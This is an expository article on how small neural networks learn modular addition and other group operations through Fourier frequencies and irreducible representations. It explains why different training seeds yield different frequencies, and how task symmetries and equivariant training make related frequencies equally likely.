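# Task symmetry and the frequencies that neural networks learn on modular arithmetic and group operations

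## Modular addition, frequencies, and what changes between training runs

In modular addition, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and a sum that reaches p starts again at 0, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 6 is 2. Small neural networks learn this task easily, and it has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover a network's algorithm from its weights and activations. Researchers know the algorithm for this task in some detail. It depends on a handful of whole numbers, called frequencies. Retraining the same architecture from another random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights) produces different frequencies.

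Some of that variation is smaller than it seems, because multiplying every number by a fixed factor can preserve the addition table while turning one frequency into another. Two runs may therefore differ only in how the numbers are labeled. We need to understand the circuit before we can ask how much of the variation this explains.

### The task

A training example is a pair (a, b) together with the answer c = (a + b) mod p. Each number is a token, which the network receives as a one-hot vector with p entries, all 0 except for a 1 in that token's position. Any two distinct one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the input doesn't encode that 5 is next to 6 or larger than 4, and any order the numbers have inside the network must come from training. The network outputs p scores, called logits, one for each candidate answer, and its prediction is the answer with the highest logit.

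Multiplication shows that the names of the tokens matter little. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so this multiplication table is an addition table modulo 112 with the tokens renamed. The transformer approximately implements the addition algorithm on the exponents, with frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. A single token's embedding (the list of numbers the network learns for it) has no visible structure, but each coordinate is close to a sine wave when plotted across all tokens against their exponents.

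Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that most later work copies, reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. Training ran for 40,000 passes with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. The network memorised its training pairs early on but failed on the rest until about pass 10,000, when its accuracy on them began rising to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking, and they analysed the network to explain it.

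### The circuit

What they found is trigonometry. Pick a whole number k, the frequency, and write w = 2πk/p. The embedding places the number a on a circle at angle wa, by storing cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. The middle layers then add the two angles, using the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

The output weights rotate the result back by wc for each candidate c, which yields cos(w(a+b−c)). This last step is linear in quantities already present, so a single matrix can do it. The network runs the procedure for several frequencies in parallel and adds up the results:

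logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p),

where the sum runs over the key frequencies, the few that the output depends on, and the αₖ are positive weights. Every cosine in the sum equals 1 at the correct answer. At a wrong answer the cosines disagree and partly cancel. The frequencies k and p − k give the same cosine and count as one, which leaves (p − 1)/2 frequencies for an odd prime p: three for p = 7, and 56 for p = 113.

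Take p = 7, k = 2, a = 3 and b = 6, and measure angles in sevenths of a turn. The number 3 sits at 2 × 3 = 6 sevenths. The number 6 sits at 12 sevenths, which is 5 after a full turn. Adding gives 11, or 4 after a full turn, and the number that sits at 4 sevenths is 2, because 2 × 2 = 4. So the answer is 2, as it should be. The scores for all seven candidates, with frequency 1 alongside for comparison, are these:

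| Candidate c | Position for k = 2 (sevenths of a turn) | Score, k = 2 | Score, k = 1 | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.90 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

With either frequency alone, the right answer, 2, scores highest. The highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 3 at k = 1, the numbers on either side of 2, but 5 and 6 at k = 2. Because they differ, adding the two columns widens the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one from 0.38 to 1.60.

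A network needs more than one frequency because a single cosine barely separates the correct answer from the next-highest one. With p = 113, the gap is only 0.0015. Larger weights would widen it, but weight decay penalises them. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that a number of randomly drawn frequencies proportional to log p is enough, with high probability, for a comfortable gap. In their experiments, the number of frequencies per network grew roughly as log p. Single-frequency solutions appeared rarely, at the edge of the range of training settings.

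Adding angles requires multiplying cosines, and an ordinary neuron only adds its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how this works out in a two-layer network, where each neuron ends up with a single frequency and a phase φ (a starting angle). Such a neuron receives cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ). Suppose that its nonlinear function is squaring. The result is then

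2cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [1 + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)],

which contains the summed angle. The neuron's output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), and multiplying the two produces the wanted term cos(w(a+b−c)) along with leftovers that depend on φ. Across many neurons with evenly spread phases the leftovers cancel and the wanted term stays. The networks themselves used ReLU, a function that sets negative inputs to zero, but when He and colleagues swapped in squaring after training, accuracy stayed perfect.

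The factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) remains. It is close to zero when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle for frequency k, so the neurons of that frequency contribute almost nothing and the network has to rely on other frequencies.

The evidence that trained transformers work this way is strong. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, only six of the 56 frequencies had appreciable weight in the embedding, and the later layers made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits was mostly noise.

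### Frequencies as irreducible representations

The same circuit can be described in terms of groups, which extends the question beyond addition. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. The operation is associative, one element is neutral, and every element has an inverse. The numbers 0 to n − 1 under addition modulo n form the cyclic group Cₙ, which one can picture as the rotations of a regular n-sided polygon.

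A representation ρ of a group assigns an invertible matrix to every element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), where ab is a combined with b. For Cₙ and a frequency k, let ρₖ(a) be the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates the plane by 2πka/n. This is a representation because rotating by a's angle and then by b's angle is the same as rotating by the angle of a + b. It is also irreducible (an "irrep"), meaning that no choice of axes splits all its matrices into smaller blocks, because a rotation changes the direction of every line through the origin unless it is a half turn or no turn at all. For odd n, the real irreps of Cₙ are exactly these rotations, one for each k from 1 to (n − 1)/2, plus a trivial one that sends every element to the number 1. The frequencies k and n − k rotate in opposite directions, and a reflection turns one into the other, so they count as a single irrep.

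A frequency is therefore an irrep of a cyclic group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) made this connection and used it to generalise the circuit to any finite group. In the general circuit, the network maps a and b to the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when c is the correct answer. The trace of a rotation by θ is 2cos θ, so on a cyclic group the score is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/n), the cosine from before. Each irrep gives one circuit, and a network can contain any selection of these circuits.

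### Four runs on the same task

The selection is where training runs part ways. Chughtai and colleagues trained four transformers on addition modulo 113, with the same architecture as in the grokking experiment and a different seed for each. All four implemented the circuit, and the cosine formula accounted for 95% to 98% of the variance in their logits. Their key frequencies were these:

| Seed | Key frequencies, in the order learned | Test loss |
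|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The test losses are all tiny, so every run solved the task. Frequency 56 is the only one that appears in more than one run, in runs 1 and 3. Random draws of the same sizes from the 56 available frequencies would produce about 1.3 such overlaps on average, so the table looks much like the result of random selection. Four runs are too few to rule out a mild preference for some frequencies.

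Other experiments show the same scatter. Besides their main network, Nanda and colleagues trained four more with the same set-up, and these ended with {2, 9, 19, 31}, {40, 44, 53}, {31, 45, 49, 52} and {17, 32, 42, 51}. The number of frequencies moves too, from three to five in their runs. A change of architecture moves it further: the four simpler networks without attention that Chughtai and colleagues trained modulo 113 had between 10 and 15 key frequencies each. (Their threshold for "key" was low, so those longer lists may include frequencies that matter little.)

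Changing only the initial weights can substantially change what a network learns. In some experiments the seed also determines which pairs go into the training set, so differences between runs could come from the data. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) holds the split constant for addition modulo 31, so that runs with the same learning rule differ only in their initial weights. The logits of these runs still have a correlation of just 0.446. Networks with identical logits would score 1, while networks that followed the formula exactly but shared no frequencies would score 0, because cosines of different frequencies are uncorrelated.

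Some networks, however, learn every frequency. He and colleagues trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on the full table for addition modulo 23, and the neurons collectively covered all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same for a generalised form of modular addition, with the neurons spread almost evenly over the frequencies. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks with a trainable embedding or more than one hidden layer learn only a few frequencies. When a network learns every frequency, the set cannot vary between seeds, so the question of why it varies applies only to networks that learn only some of them.

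### Weak and strong universality

Chughtai and colleagues ran these experiments to test the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks converge on similar internal features and circuits. The hypothesis matters for interpretability because, if it is true, researchers can learn something about the other networks by analyzing one; otherwise, they may have to analyze each network separately.

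They split the hypothesis in two. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share only common underlying principles, and each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. They found evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Across seven groups, two architectures and four seeds each, the same family of circuits appeared every time, but which members of the family appeared, how many, and in what order varied with the seed, "even when the training data and architecture are identical". Someone who had studied only run 1 above would understand how run 4 works but could not predict its frequencies. They still hoped for a "periodic table" listing all the features that such networks can learn.

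That verdict is still largely accepted. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) restates it in the same terms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the wider field, also finds that recurring features and circuits support weak universality, while strong universality has less support.

Other researchers argued in 2023 that even the algorithm varies, because some networks compute the summed angle directly (the "clock"), others average the two points on the circle (the "pizza"), and one network can contain both. McCracken and colleagues answer that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports shared geometry across networks and concludes that universality may be true after all. This dispute is about how a network adds angles, so it doesn't explain why one network has frequency 16 and another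 has frequency 11.

McCracken and colleagues take each neuron's activations and re-sort the inputs by a step size that depends on the neuron's frequency. When the modulus is prime, every neuron then looks like a neuron of frequency 1. In the p = 7 example, the angle of a at frequency 2 is 2π·2·a/7, which is also the angle of 2a at frequency 1. If we rename every number a as 2a (mod 7), in both inputs and answers, the addition table stays correct and a frequency-2 network becomes a frequency-1 network. The tokens have no inherent order, so the task is the same under either set of names.

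The 2023 comparison used the usual frequency labels, under which runs 1 and 4 share no frequencies. But those labels depend on how the tokens are numbered, and the network never receives that numbering. Re-sorting neuron by neuron doesn't show whether two runs learned the same solution, because it allows each frequency to be renamed separately. For the solutions to be the same, a single renaming applied to the whole network must map every key frequency of one run to a key frequency of the other. The 2023 experiments, on their own terms, therefore cannot determine which differences between seeds are only differences in labeling and which are different solutions.

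## Task symmetries and how they permute frequencies and representations

Renaming each number modulo 7 to its double preserves the addition table, but most renamings don't. If we swap 1 and 2 and leave the other numbers alone, the true statement 1 + 1 = 2 becomes 2 + 2 = 1, which is false. Before comparing training runs, we need to know which renamings preserve the table and what each does to a frequency.

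### The relabellings that preserve a task

A network reads its first input, reads its second input and scores its answers in three different places, so each of the three can have its own relabelling. Let α relabel the first input, β the second and γ the answer, where each is a one-to-one map of the group's elements onto themselves. The three together form a task symmetry if

γ(a·b) = α(a)·β(b) for all a and b.

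In other words, whenever (a, b, c) is a correct triple, (α(a), β(b), γ(c)) is one too. Algebraists call such a triple an autotopism.

Addition modulo n has two obvious kinds of symmetry. A translation adds a constant s to the first input, a constant t to the second, and s + t to the answer. An automorphism applies the same map h to both inputs and the answer, where h preserves addition, meaning that h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b). Doubling modulo 7 is an automorphism.

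There is nothing else, and the proof is short enough to give for any group. Let e be the neutral element, and write s = α(e) and t = β(e). Putting b = e in the definition gives γ(a) = α(a)·t, and putting a = e gives γ(b) = s·β(b). So γ, s and t already determine α and β. Now strip the two constants off γ by defining h(x) = s⁻¹·γ(x)·t⁻¹. Then

h(a)·h(b) = s⁻¹·γ(a)·t⁻¹·s⁻¹·γ(b)·t⁻¹ = s⁻¹·α(a)·β(b)·t⁻¹ = s⁻¹·γ(a·b)·t⁻¹ = h(a·b),

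so h is an automorphism, and the three relabellings are

α(a) = s·h(a), β(b) = h(b)·t, γ(c) = s·h(c)·t.

*About the autotopisms of abelian groups* (Clavier, 2012) proves this for finite commutative groups and extends it to all groups and to some structures that are not quite groups. *On the structure of left and right F-, SM- and E-quasigroups* (2008) contains the same theorem for groups. Since one can choose s, t and h independently, a group G has |G|² × |Aut(G)| task symmetries, where Aut(G) is the set of its automorphisms. Addition modulo 7 has 49 × 6 = 294 task symmetries, out of about 128 billion ways to relabel the two inputs and the answer, and addition modulo 113 has 1,430,128.

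A slightly wider definition of symmetry would also allow permuting the two inputs and the answer. *The geometry of diagonal groups* (2020) treats a group's multiplication table as a geometric object whose full symmetry group includes all six permutations of rows, columns and entries. For a network, only swapping the two inputs makes sense, because the other exchanges would turn an answer into an input. For addition, this swap changes no frequency.

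### Translations shift phases and automorphisms change frequencies

Take the wave cos(2πka/p) that a network uses for frequency k. Replace a by a + s and it becomes

cos(2πk(a+s)/p) = cos(2πka/p + 2πks/p),

a wave of the same frequency that starts at a different point. Replace a by ua instead and it becomes

cos(2πk(ua)/p) = cos(2π(uk)a/p),

a wave of frequency uk with its starting point unchanged. Complex numbers make the contrast plainer still. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep-learning theory, writes the waves as χₖ(x) = exp(2πikx/p) and proves that χₖ(x + c) = χₖ(c)·χₖ(x). A translation therefore only multiplies each wave by a constant of size 1. By the same definition χₖ(ux) is χᵤₖ(x), so multiplication by u exchanges whole waves.

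The effect on a single neuron follows. McCracken and colleagues work with an idealised neuron that has a frequency f and two whole-number shifts, s₁ and s₂. Its input weights are cos(2πf(a − s₁)/n) and cos(2πf(b − s₂)/n), and its output weight for candidate c is proportional to cos(2πf(c − s₁ − s₂)/n). Translating the inputs by s and t lowers the two shifts by s and t and lowers the output shift by s + t, which gives another neuron of the same form and frequency. Multiplying everything by u gives a neuron of frequency uf with shifts u⁻¹s₁ and u⁻¹s₂. For a prime modulus, some task symmetry turns any idealised neuron into any other, apart from its overall strength. Their re-sorting of inputs, which makes every neuron look like one of frequency 1, is the automorphism with u = f⁻¹. (Real neurons can have any phase, while a translation moves a phase only in steps of 2π/p, so for them the match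 is approximate.)

After the network sums its neurons, translating a by s, b by t and c by s + t leaves the logits unchanged, because the logits depend on a + b − c and (a + s) + (b + t) − (c + s + t) = a + b − c. Only automorphisms can change which frequencies a network uses.

The automorphisms of the cyclic group of integers modulo n under addition are the multiplications by units, which are the numbers that share no factor greater than 1 with n. If an automorphism h sends 1 to u, it must send 2 = 1 + 1 to 2u, and in general x to ux. This map is reversible exactly when u has a multiplicative inverse modulo n, that is, when u is a unit.

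When p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a unit, so multiplying by u = j·k⁻¹ turns any frequency k into any other frequency j. All (p − 1)/2 frequencies therefore form a single orbit, the set of frequencies that the symmetries can reach from a given one. Because k and p − k count as the same frequency, u and −u rearrange the frequencies in the same way, and the p − 1 units produce only (p − 1)/2 different rearrangements. Composite moduli have fewer units, and their frequencies fall into several orbits.

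The frequency labels for the multiplication transformer in *The Discrete-Log Clock* depend on an arbitrary choice of base. If we write each token as a power of 3, the frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. Writing the tokens as powers of 27, which is 3³, triples every frequency modulo 112, so the same trained weights then have frequencies 6, 24, 29 and 56.

### The relabelled network

Write f(a, b, c) for the logit that a network f gives to candidate c on inputs a and b. For a unit u, define a second network by

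f′(a, b, c) = f(ua, ub, uc).

It answers (a, b) correctly exactly when f answers (ua, ub) correctly, so if f has learned the whole table, f′ has too. And if f follows the cosine formula with a set K of key frequencies, then

f′(a, b, c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(ua + ub − uc)/p) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2π(uk)(a + b − c)/p),

so f′ uses the set uK, meaning every member of K multiplied by u. The weights αₖ travel with their frequencies. If the strongest frequency in f was k, the strongest in f′ is uk.

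The network f′ passes the doubled numbers to f, which doubles the frequencies. Renaming each token a in a trained network to 2a instead halves them, which is why the renaming in the p = 7 example turned frequency 2 into frequency 1. Both operations are task symmetries, and each undoes the other.

f′ is a network of the same architecture, and one can build it without any training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* writes its two-layer network as an average over M neurons,

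f(a, b, c) = (1/M) Σₘ Aₘ · ξₘ(c) · σ(θₘ(a) + θ′ₘ(b)),

where θₘ and θ′ₘ hold neuron m's weights for the two inputs, ξₘ holds its output weights, Aₘ is a scale and σ is the squaring function. Replacing θₘ(a) by θₘ(ua), θ′ₘ(b) by θ′ₘ(ub) and ξₘ(c) by ξₘ(uc) produces f′. These are the old weights in a new order. Their sizes don't change, so the penalty from weight decay is the same for both networks.

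This construction works for any task symmetry when the two inputs have separate weights, as they do here and in the attention-free networks of Chughtai and colleagues. Their transformer uses one embedding table for both inputs, so reordering that table relabels both in the same way. The construction then still works for all automorphisms, but among translations it works only for those with s = t. This restriction doesn't affect how the symmetries permute frequencies, because translations don't change frequencies.

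Take p = 11, which has five frequencies, and u = 2. Frequency 1 goes to 2, and 2 goes to 4. Doubling 4 gives 8, which counts as 11 − 8 = 3. Doubling 3 gives 6, which counts as 5, and doubling 5 gives 10, which counts as 1. The chain is

1 → 2 → 4 → 3 → 5 → 1,

so repeated doubling alone visits every frequency. The five possible rearrangements are these:

| Multiply by | 1 becomes | 2 becomes | 3 becomes | 4 becomes | 5 becomes |
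|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 or 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 or 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 or 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 or 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose that f uses only frequency 1 and receives the inputs 4 and 9, whose sum modulo 11 is 2. Its score for the wrong candidate 3 is cos(2π/11) = 0.84. Let f′ be the relabelled network with u = 2. For the same inputs and candidate, f′ returns the score that f gives candidate 6 on inputs 8 and 7. The right answer there is 4, two steps away from 6, so the score is cos(4π/11) = 0.42, which is what a frequency-2 network gives candidate 3 on the original inputs. Both f and f′ give the right answer a score of 1, so they always choose the same answer, but they score the wrong candidates differently.

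A relabelling multiplies all of a network's frequencies by the same factor. Run 1 of the transformers modulo 113 had key frequencies 16, 30 and 56, and run 4 had 11, 12 and 18. The factor 36 turns 16 into 11, since 16 × 36 = 576 = 5 × 113 + 11. It also turns 56 into 18, but it turns 30 into 50, whereas run 4 has 12. After this relabelling, the two runs share two of their three frequencies, up from none.

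### Irreps of other groups

For a general group the network's score is a weighted sum of traces tr ρ(abc⁻¹), one for each key irrep ρ. Apply a task symmetry with constants s and t and automorphism φ, and the element inside the trace becomes

s·φ(a) · φ(b)·t · (s·φ(c)·t)⁻¹ = s·φ(abc⁻¹)·s⁻¹.

The constant t has cancelled, and taking the trace removes the constant s because tr(MNM⁻¹) = tr(N). This leaves tr ρ(φ(abc⁻¹)). As in the cyclic case, the translations do not affect the score, and the automorphism replaces each irrep ρ by ρ∘φ, the map that applies φ and then ρ.

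The new map is also an irrep. It respects the group operation because φ and ρ both do. It uses the same matrices as ρ, assigned to different elements, so its dimension is the same and there is still no choice of axes that splits them.

Many automorphisms achieve nothing by this. An inner automorphism has the form φ(x) = gxg⁻¹ for some fixed element g, and then

ρ(gxg⁻¹) = ρ(g)ρ(x)ρ(g)⁻¹,

which is ρ seen in different axes. Mathematicians call two such representations equivalent and count them as one irrep. There is another way to see why nothing happens: an inner automorphism is a translation by g on the left combined with one by g⁻¹ on the right, and translations don't change irreps. Only the remaining automorphisms, the outer ones, can exchange irreps. In a commutative group gxg⁻¹ is just x, so every automorphism except the identity is outer, including the multiplications by units.

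One can use a character table to check whether an automorphism exchanges irreps. The elements x and gxg⁻¹ belong to the same conjugacy class, and a representation has the same trace on every member of a class. The character table lists these traces, with a row for each irrep and a column for each class. The traces determine the irrep up to equivalence. An automorphism permutes the columns and sends each irrep to the one whose row matches the permuted traces.

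The dihedral group Dₚ consists of the p rotations and p reflections of a regular p-sided polygon. For an odd prime p, it has the trivial irrep, a sign irrep that sends rotations to 1 and reflections to −1, and (p − 1)/2 two-dimensional irreps. The k-th of these sends the basic rotation r to a rotation by 2πk/p, much as frequency k does. For any unit u, Dₚ has an automorphism that sends r to rᵘ and fixes one chosen reflection. This automorphism maps the k-th irrep to the uk-th, so the two-dimensional irreps form a single orbit. That orbit has 29 irreps for D₅₉ and 30 for D₆₁, the two dihedral groups that Chughtai and colleagues used. The automorphisms fix the trivial and sign irreps.

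S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, has no outer automorphism, so each of its seven irreps is alone in its orbit. A relabelling can therefore change the weights of a network trained on S₅ but not the network's key representations.

The group A₅ consists of the even permutations of five objects (those made of an even number of swaps). It has 60 elements and irreps of dimensions 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5. It is also the group of rotations of an icosahedron, and both three-dimensional irreps represent its elements as these rotations. One irrep sends the cycle (12345) to a rotation by 72°, with trace 1 + 2cos 72° ≈ 1.62, while the other sends it to a rotation by 144°, with trace about −0.62. The two traces are swapped for five-cycles in the other conjugacy class, and the two irreps have equal traces on all elements that are not five-cycles.

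In S₅ all 24 five-cycles are conjugate, but in A₅ they split into two classes of 12, because the permutations that conjugate one class to the other are odd and so not in A₅. Conjugating A₅ by one of these odd permutations, such as (12), gives an automorphism that exchanges the two classes and therefore the two three-dimensional irreps. This automorphism is outer because conjugation by an element of A₅ cannot produce it. Chughtai and colleagues note that the six-dimensional irrep of S₅ splits into these two irreps when restricted to A₅. Under S₅ they form a single irrep because the odd permutations exchange them.

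S₆, the group of all 720 permutations of six points, is the only symmetric group with an outer automorphism. Six points form 15 pairs, and there are exactly six ways to sort these pairs into five sets of three so that each set covers all six points. Permuting the points also permutes these six arrangements. If we number the arrangements from 1 to 6, each permutation of the points gives a second permutation, and the map from the first to the second is an outer automorphism.

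The outer automorphism of S6 doesn't preserve cycle type. Nuida (2015), in *Note: The Outer Automorphism of S6*, gives an explicit version that sends the single swap (12) to the triple swap (12)(34)(56), and (23) to (16)(24)(35). The product of (12) and (23) is a single three-cycle, while the product of their images is a pair of three-cycles. The automorphism exchanges single swaps with triple swaps (15 of each), three-cycles with pairs of three-cycles (40 of each), and permutations such as (12)(345) with six-cycles (120 of each). It maps every other conjugacy class to itself.

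S₆ has four five-dimensional irreps. Mathematicians label the irreps of a symmetric group by ways of writing its number of objects as a sum, so the standard irrep, which comes from ordinary permutation matrices, is 5+1. Its product with the sign irrep is 2+1+1+1+1, and the other two are 3+3 and 2+2+2. The table gives their traces on the six classes that move, from Groupprops' *Linear representation theory of symmetric group:S6*, a page of an online reference work on groups:

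| Irrep | (12) | (12)(34)(56) | (123) | (123)(456) | (12)(345) | (123456) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5+1 (standard) | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2+2+2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2+1+1+1+1 (standard × sign) | −3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3+3 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Swapping the columns in each neighbouring pair turns the first row into the second and the third into the fourth. The rows in each pair already agree on the classes that stay in place. So the outer automorphism exchanges the standard irrep with 2+2+2, and standard × sign with 3+3. It also exchanges the two ten-dimensional irreps. The remaining five irreps (two of dimension 1, two of dimension 9 and one of dimension 16) stay fixed, so the eleven irreps of S₆ form eight orbits.

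The even permutations, which form the group A₆, provide a cross-check. The sign irrep is 1 on all of them, so the four five-dimensional irreps of S₆ restrict to only two distinct irreps of A₆. According to Groupprops' *Linear representation theory of alternating group:A6*, an automorphism that is outer for both A₆ and S₆ swaps those two.

Chughtai and colleagues call the less familiar pair 5d-a and 5d-b. Multiplying either one by the sign irrep gives the other, but no relabelling exchanges them. One is the partner of the standard irrep and the other is the partner of standard × sign, though you can't tell from the names which is which.

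### Changes that are not task symmetries

Two trained networks can differ in other ways that look like relabelling, the simplest being the order of their hidden neurons. Renumbering the neurons in the sum above leaves f(a, b, c) unchanged for every a, b and c. A task symmetry instead reorders the weights inside each neuron by token, which usually changes the function. In the p = 11 example, the logit of a wrong candidate fell from 0.84 to 0.42. Neuron order matters when comparing two networks weight by weight, but it does not affect their frequencies.

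A change of basis inside an irrep also leaves the key representations unchanged. The network can store the point for a number a in any pair of axes, as long as the later layers use the same axes. Chughtai and colleagues had to undo this choice of axes to read representation matrices off the neurons, because the axes in a trained network rarely match the textbook ones. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to open problems for mathematicians, describes a related class of networks on finite groups, in which the function a network computes determines its weights up to a unitary change of basis at each neuron (the complex analogue of a rotation or reflection). Replacing ρ by BρB⁻¹, for an invertible matrix B, leaves every trace unchanged, and therefore every logit. Inner automorphisms have the same effect on ρ, with B = ρ(g), and so does the relabelling x → −x on a cyclic group, which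 reflects the circle and turns k into p − k.

A relabelling preserves the dimension of an irrep, but irreps of equal dimension are not always related by a relabelling. Assuming that they are is the most likely error, and an easy one to make after working with cyclic and dihedral groups of prime index, where the two-dimensional irreps are all related this way. In S₅, the standard irrep and its product with the sign are both four-dimensional, but their traces on a single swap are 2 and −2. Multiplying by the sign turns one into the other, but it changes the matrices themselves, and no renaming of the permutations has the same effect. An S₅ network that uses the standard irrep has therefore learned something different from one that uses its sign version. In S₆, the four five-dimensional irreps form two orbits of two, and relabelling can't take a network from one orbit to the other.

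Training can have symmetries that the task lacks. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, each neuron approximately climbs an energy function early in training. This function is a sum with one term for each non-trivial irrep. For a commutative group, all the terms have the same form and weight, so shuffling a neuron's wave components among the irreps leaves the energy unchanged, as long as conjugate pairs stay together. Modulo 15, this allows frequencies 1 and 3 to be exchanged, which no relabelling of the numbers can do, because 3 shares a factor with 15 and 1 does not. But this larger symmetry comes from an approximation that assumes small logits, squaring neurons and training on the full table, whereas a task symmetry depends only on the multiplication table.

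## Why symmetry makes related frequencies equally likely

Reordering the weights of a trained network by a unit u turns its set K of key frequencies into uK without further training. If the experiment treats all tokens alike, training is exactly as likely to produce uK as K. For a prime modulus, this makes every frequency equally likely.

This relies on equivariant training, which means that if we relabel the starting weights and the data, the trained network comes out relabelled in the same way. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) gives a general definition. Let A(S) be the function that a training algorithm A produces from a data set S, and let g be a transformation of the inputs. The algorithm is equivariant under g if A(g(S)) ∘ g has the same distribution as A(S). In other words, if we transform both the training inputs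 and the test inputs, the predictions stay the same, apart from differences caused by the random initial weights.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, distinguish equivariant training from an equivariant architecture, in which transforming the network's input transforms its output in a corresponding way. In their example, rotating the input of a fully connected network generally changes its output, but training the network by stochastic gradient descent from Gaussian initial weights is equivariant under rotations. Similarly, doubling all the numbers in modular addition changes the logits of any one network, but it doesn't change how training works.

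### The argument

The argument needs four conditions:

1. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, or as a learned embedding that starts out independent of the others.
2. Permuting the tokens leaves the distribution of initial weights unchanged.
3. Reordering the weights and then taking a training step gives the same result as taking the step and then reordering.
4. The training data are the full addition table, or a uniformly random part of it that changes with every seed.

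Let u be a unit, let θ be all the weights of a network, and let θ′ be the same weights reordered so that θ′ gives (a, b, c) the logit that θ gives (ua, ub, uc). For a training set S, let S′ contain the pairs (a, b) for which (ua, ub) is in S. Then θ′ has the same loss on S′ as θ has on S, or L(θ′; S′) = L(θ; S).

One-hot inputs make this reordering possible. A one-hot vector picks out one column of the first weight matrix, so exchanging two tokens has the same effect as exchanging two columns. With a learned embedding, the rows of the embedding table trade places instead. Transformers also have weights for positions in the sequence, and a relabelling leaves these alone. (*On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026) lists transformers without positional embeddings among the equivariant architectures, but there the permutation changes the order of the sequence. Here it changes the vocabulary,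 so positional embeddings do no harm.)

Standard initialisations draw every weight in a matrix independently from the same distribution, so every order of the columns is equally likely. Li and colleagues require this only for the first layer, because their labels stay the same when the inputs change. In modular addition the labels change too, so the output weights must also meet this requirement.

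For gradient descent, write the reordering as θ′ = Πθ, where Π is a permutation matrix. Differentiating L(Πθ; S′) = L(θ; S) gives

∇L(θ′; S′) = Π∇L(θ; S),

so the reordered weights have the reordered gradient. A step with learning rate η then leads to

θ′ − η∇L(θ′; S′) = Π(θ − η∇L(θ; S)),

which is the original run's next position, reordered. The same holds at every later step, and the two runs remain reordered copies of each other until the end. Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same factor, so it makes no difference. Random batches are one more random choice, and a relabelled batch is as likely as the original.

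Adam, the optimizer in many of these experiments, is also equivariant under permutations of the weights. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant. Both averages start at zero, and each weight's step depends only on its own gradient history, so permuting the weights and their histories permutes the steps in the same way. Adam isn't equivariant under rotations, because squaring each coordinate separately depends on the choice of axes. According to the overview by Li and colleagues, gradient descent from Gaussian weights is equivariant under any rotation, while Adam is equivariant under permutations and sign flips. Permutation equivariance is enough here because a relabelling is a permutation.

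Suppose that a run starts from θ with training set S and ends with the key frequencies K. The run that starts from θ′ with training set S′ ends with uK. The starting weights θ′ are as likely as θ. If S is the full table, S′ is the same set, because multiplication by u maps the table to itself. If S is a random 30% of the pairs, S′ is an equally likely 30%. So every run that ends with K has an equally likely counterpart that ends with uK.

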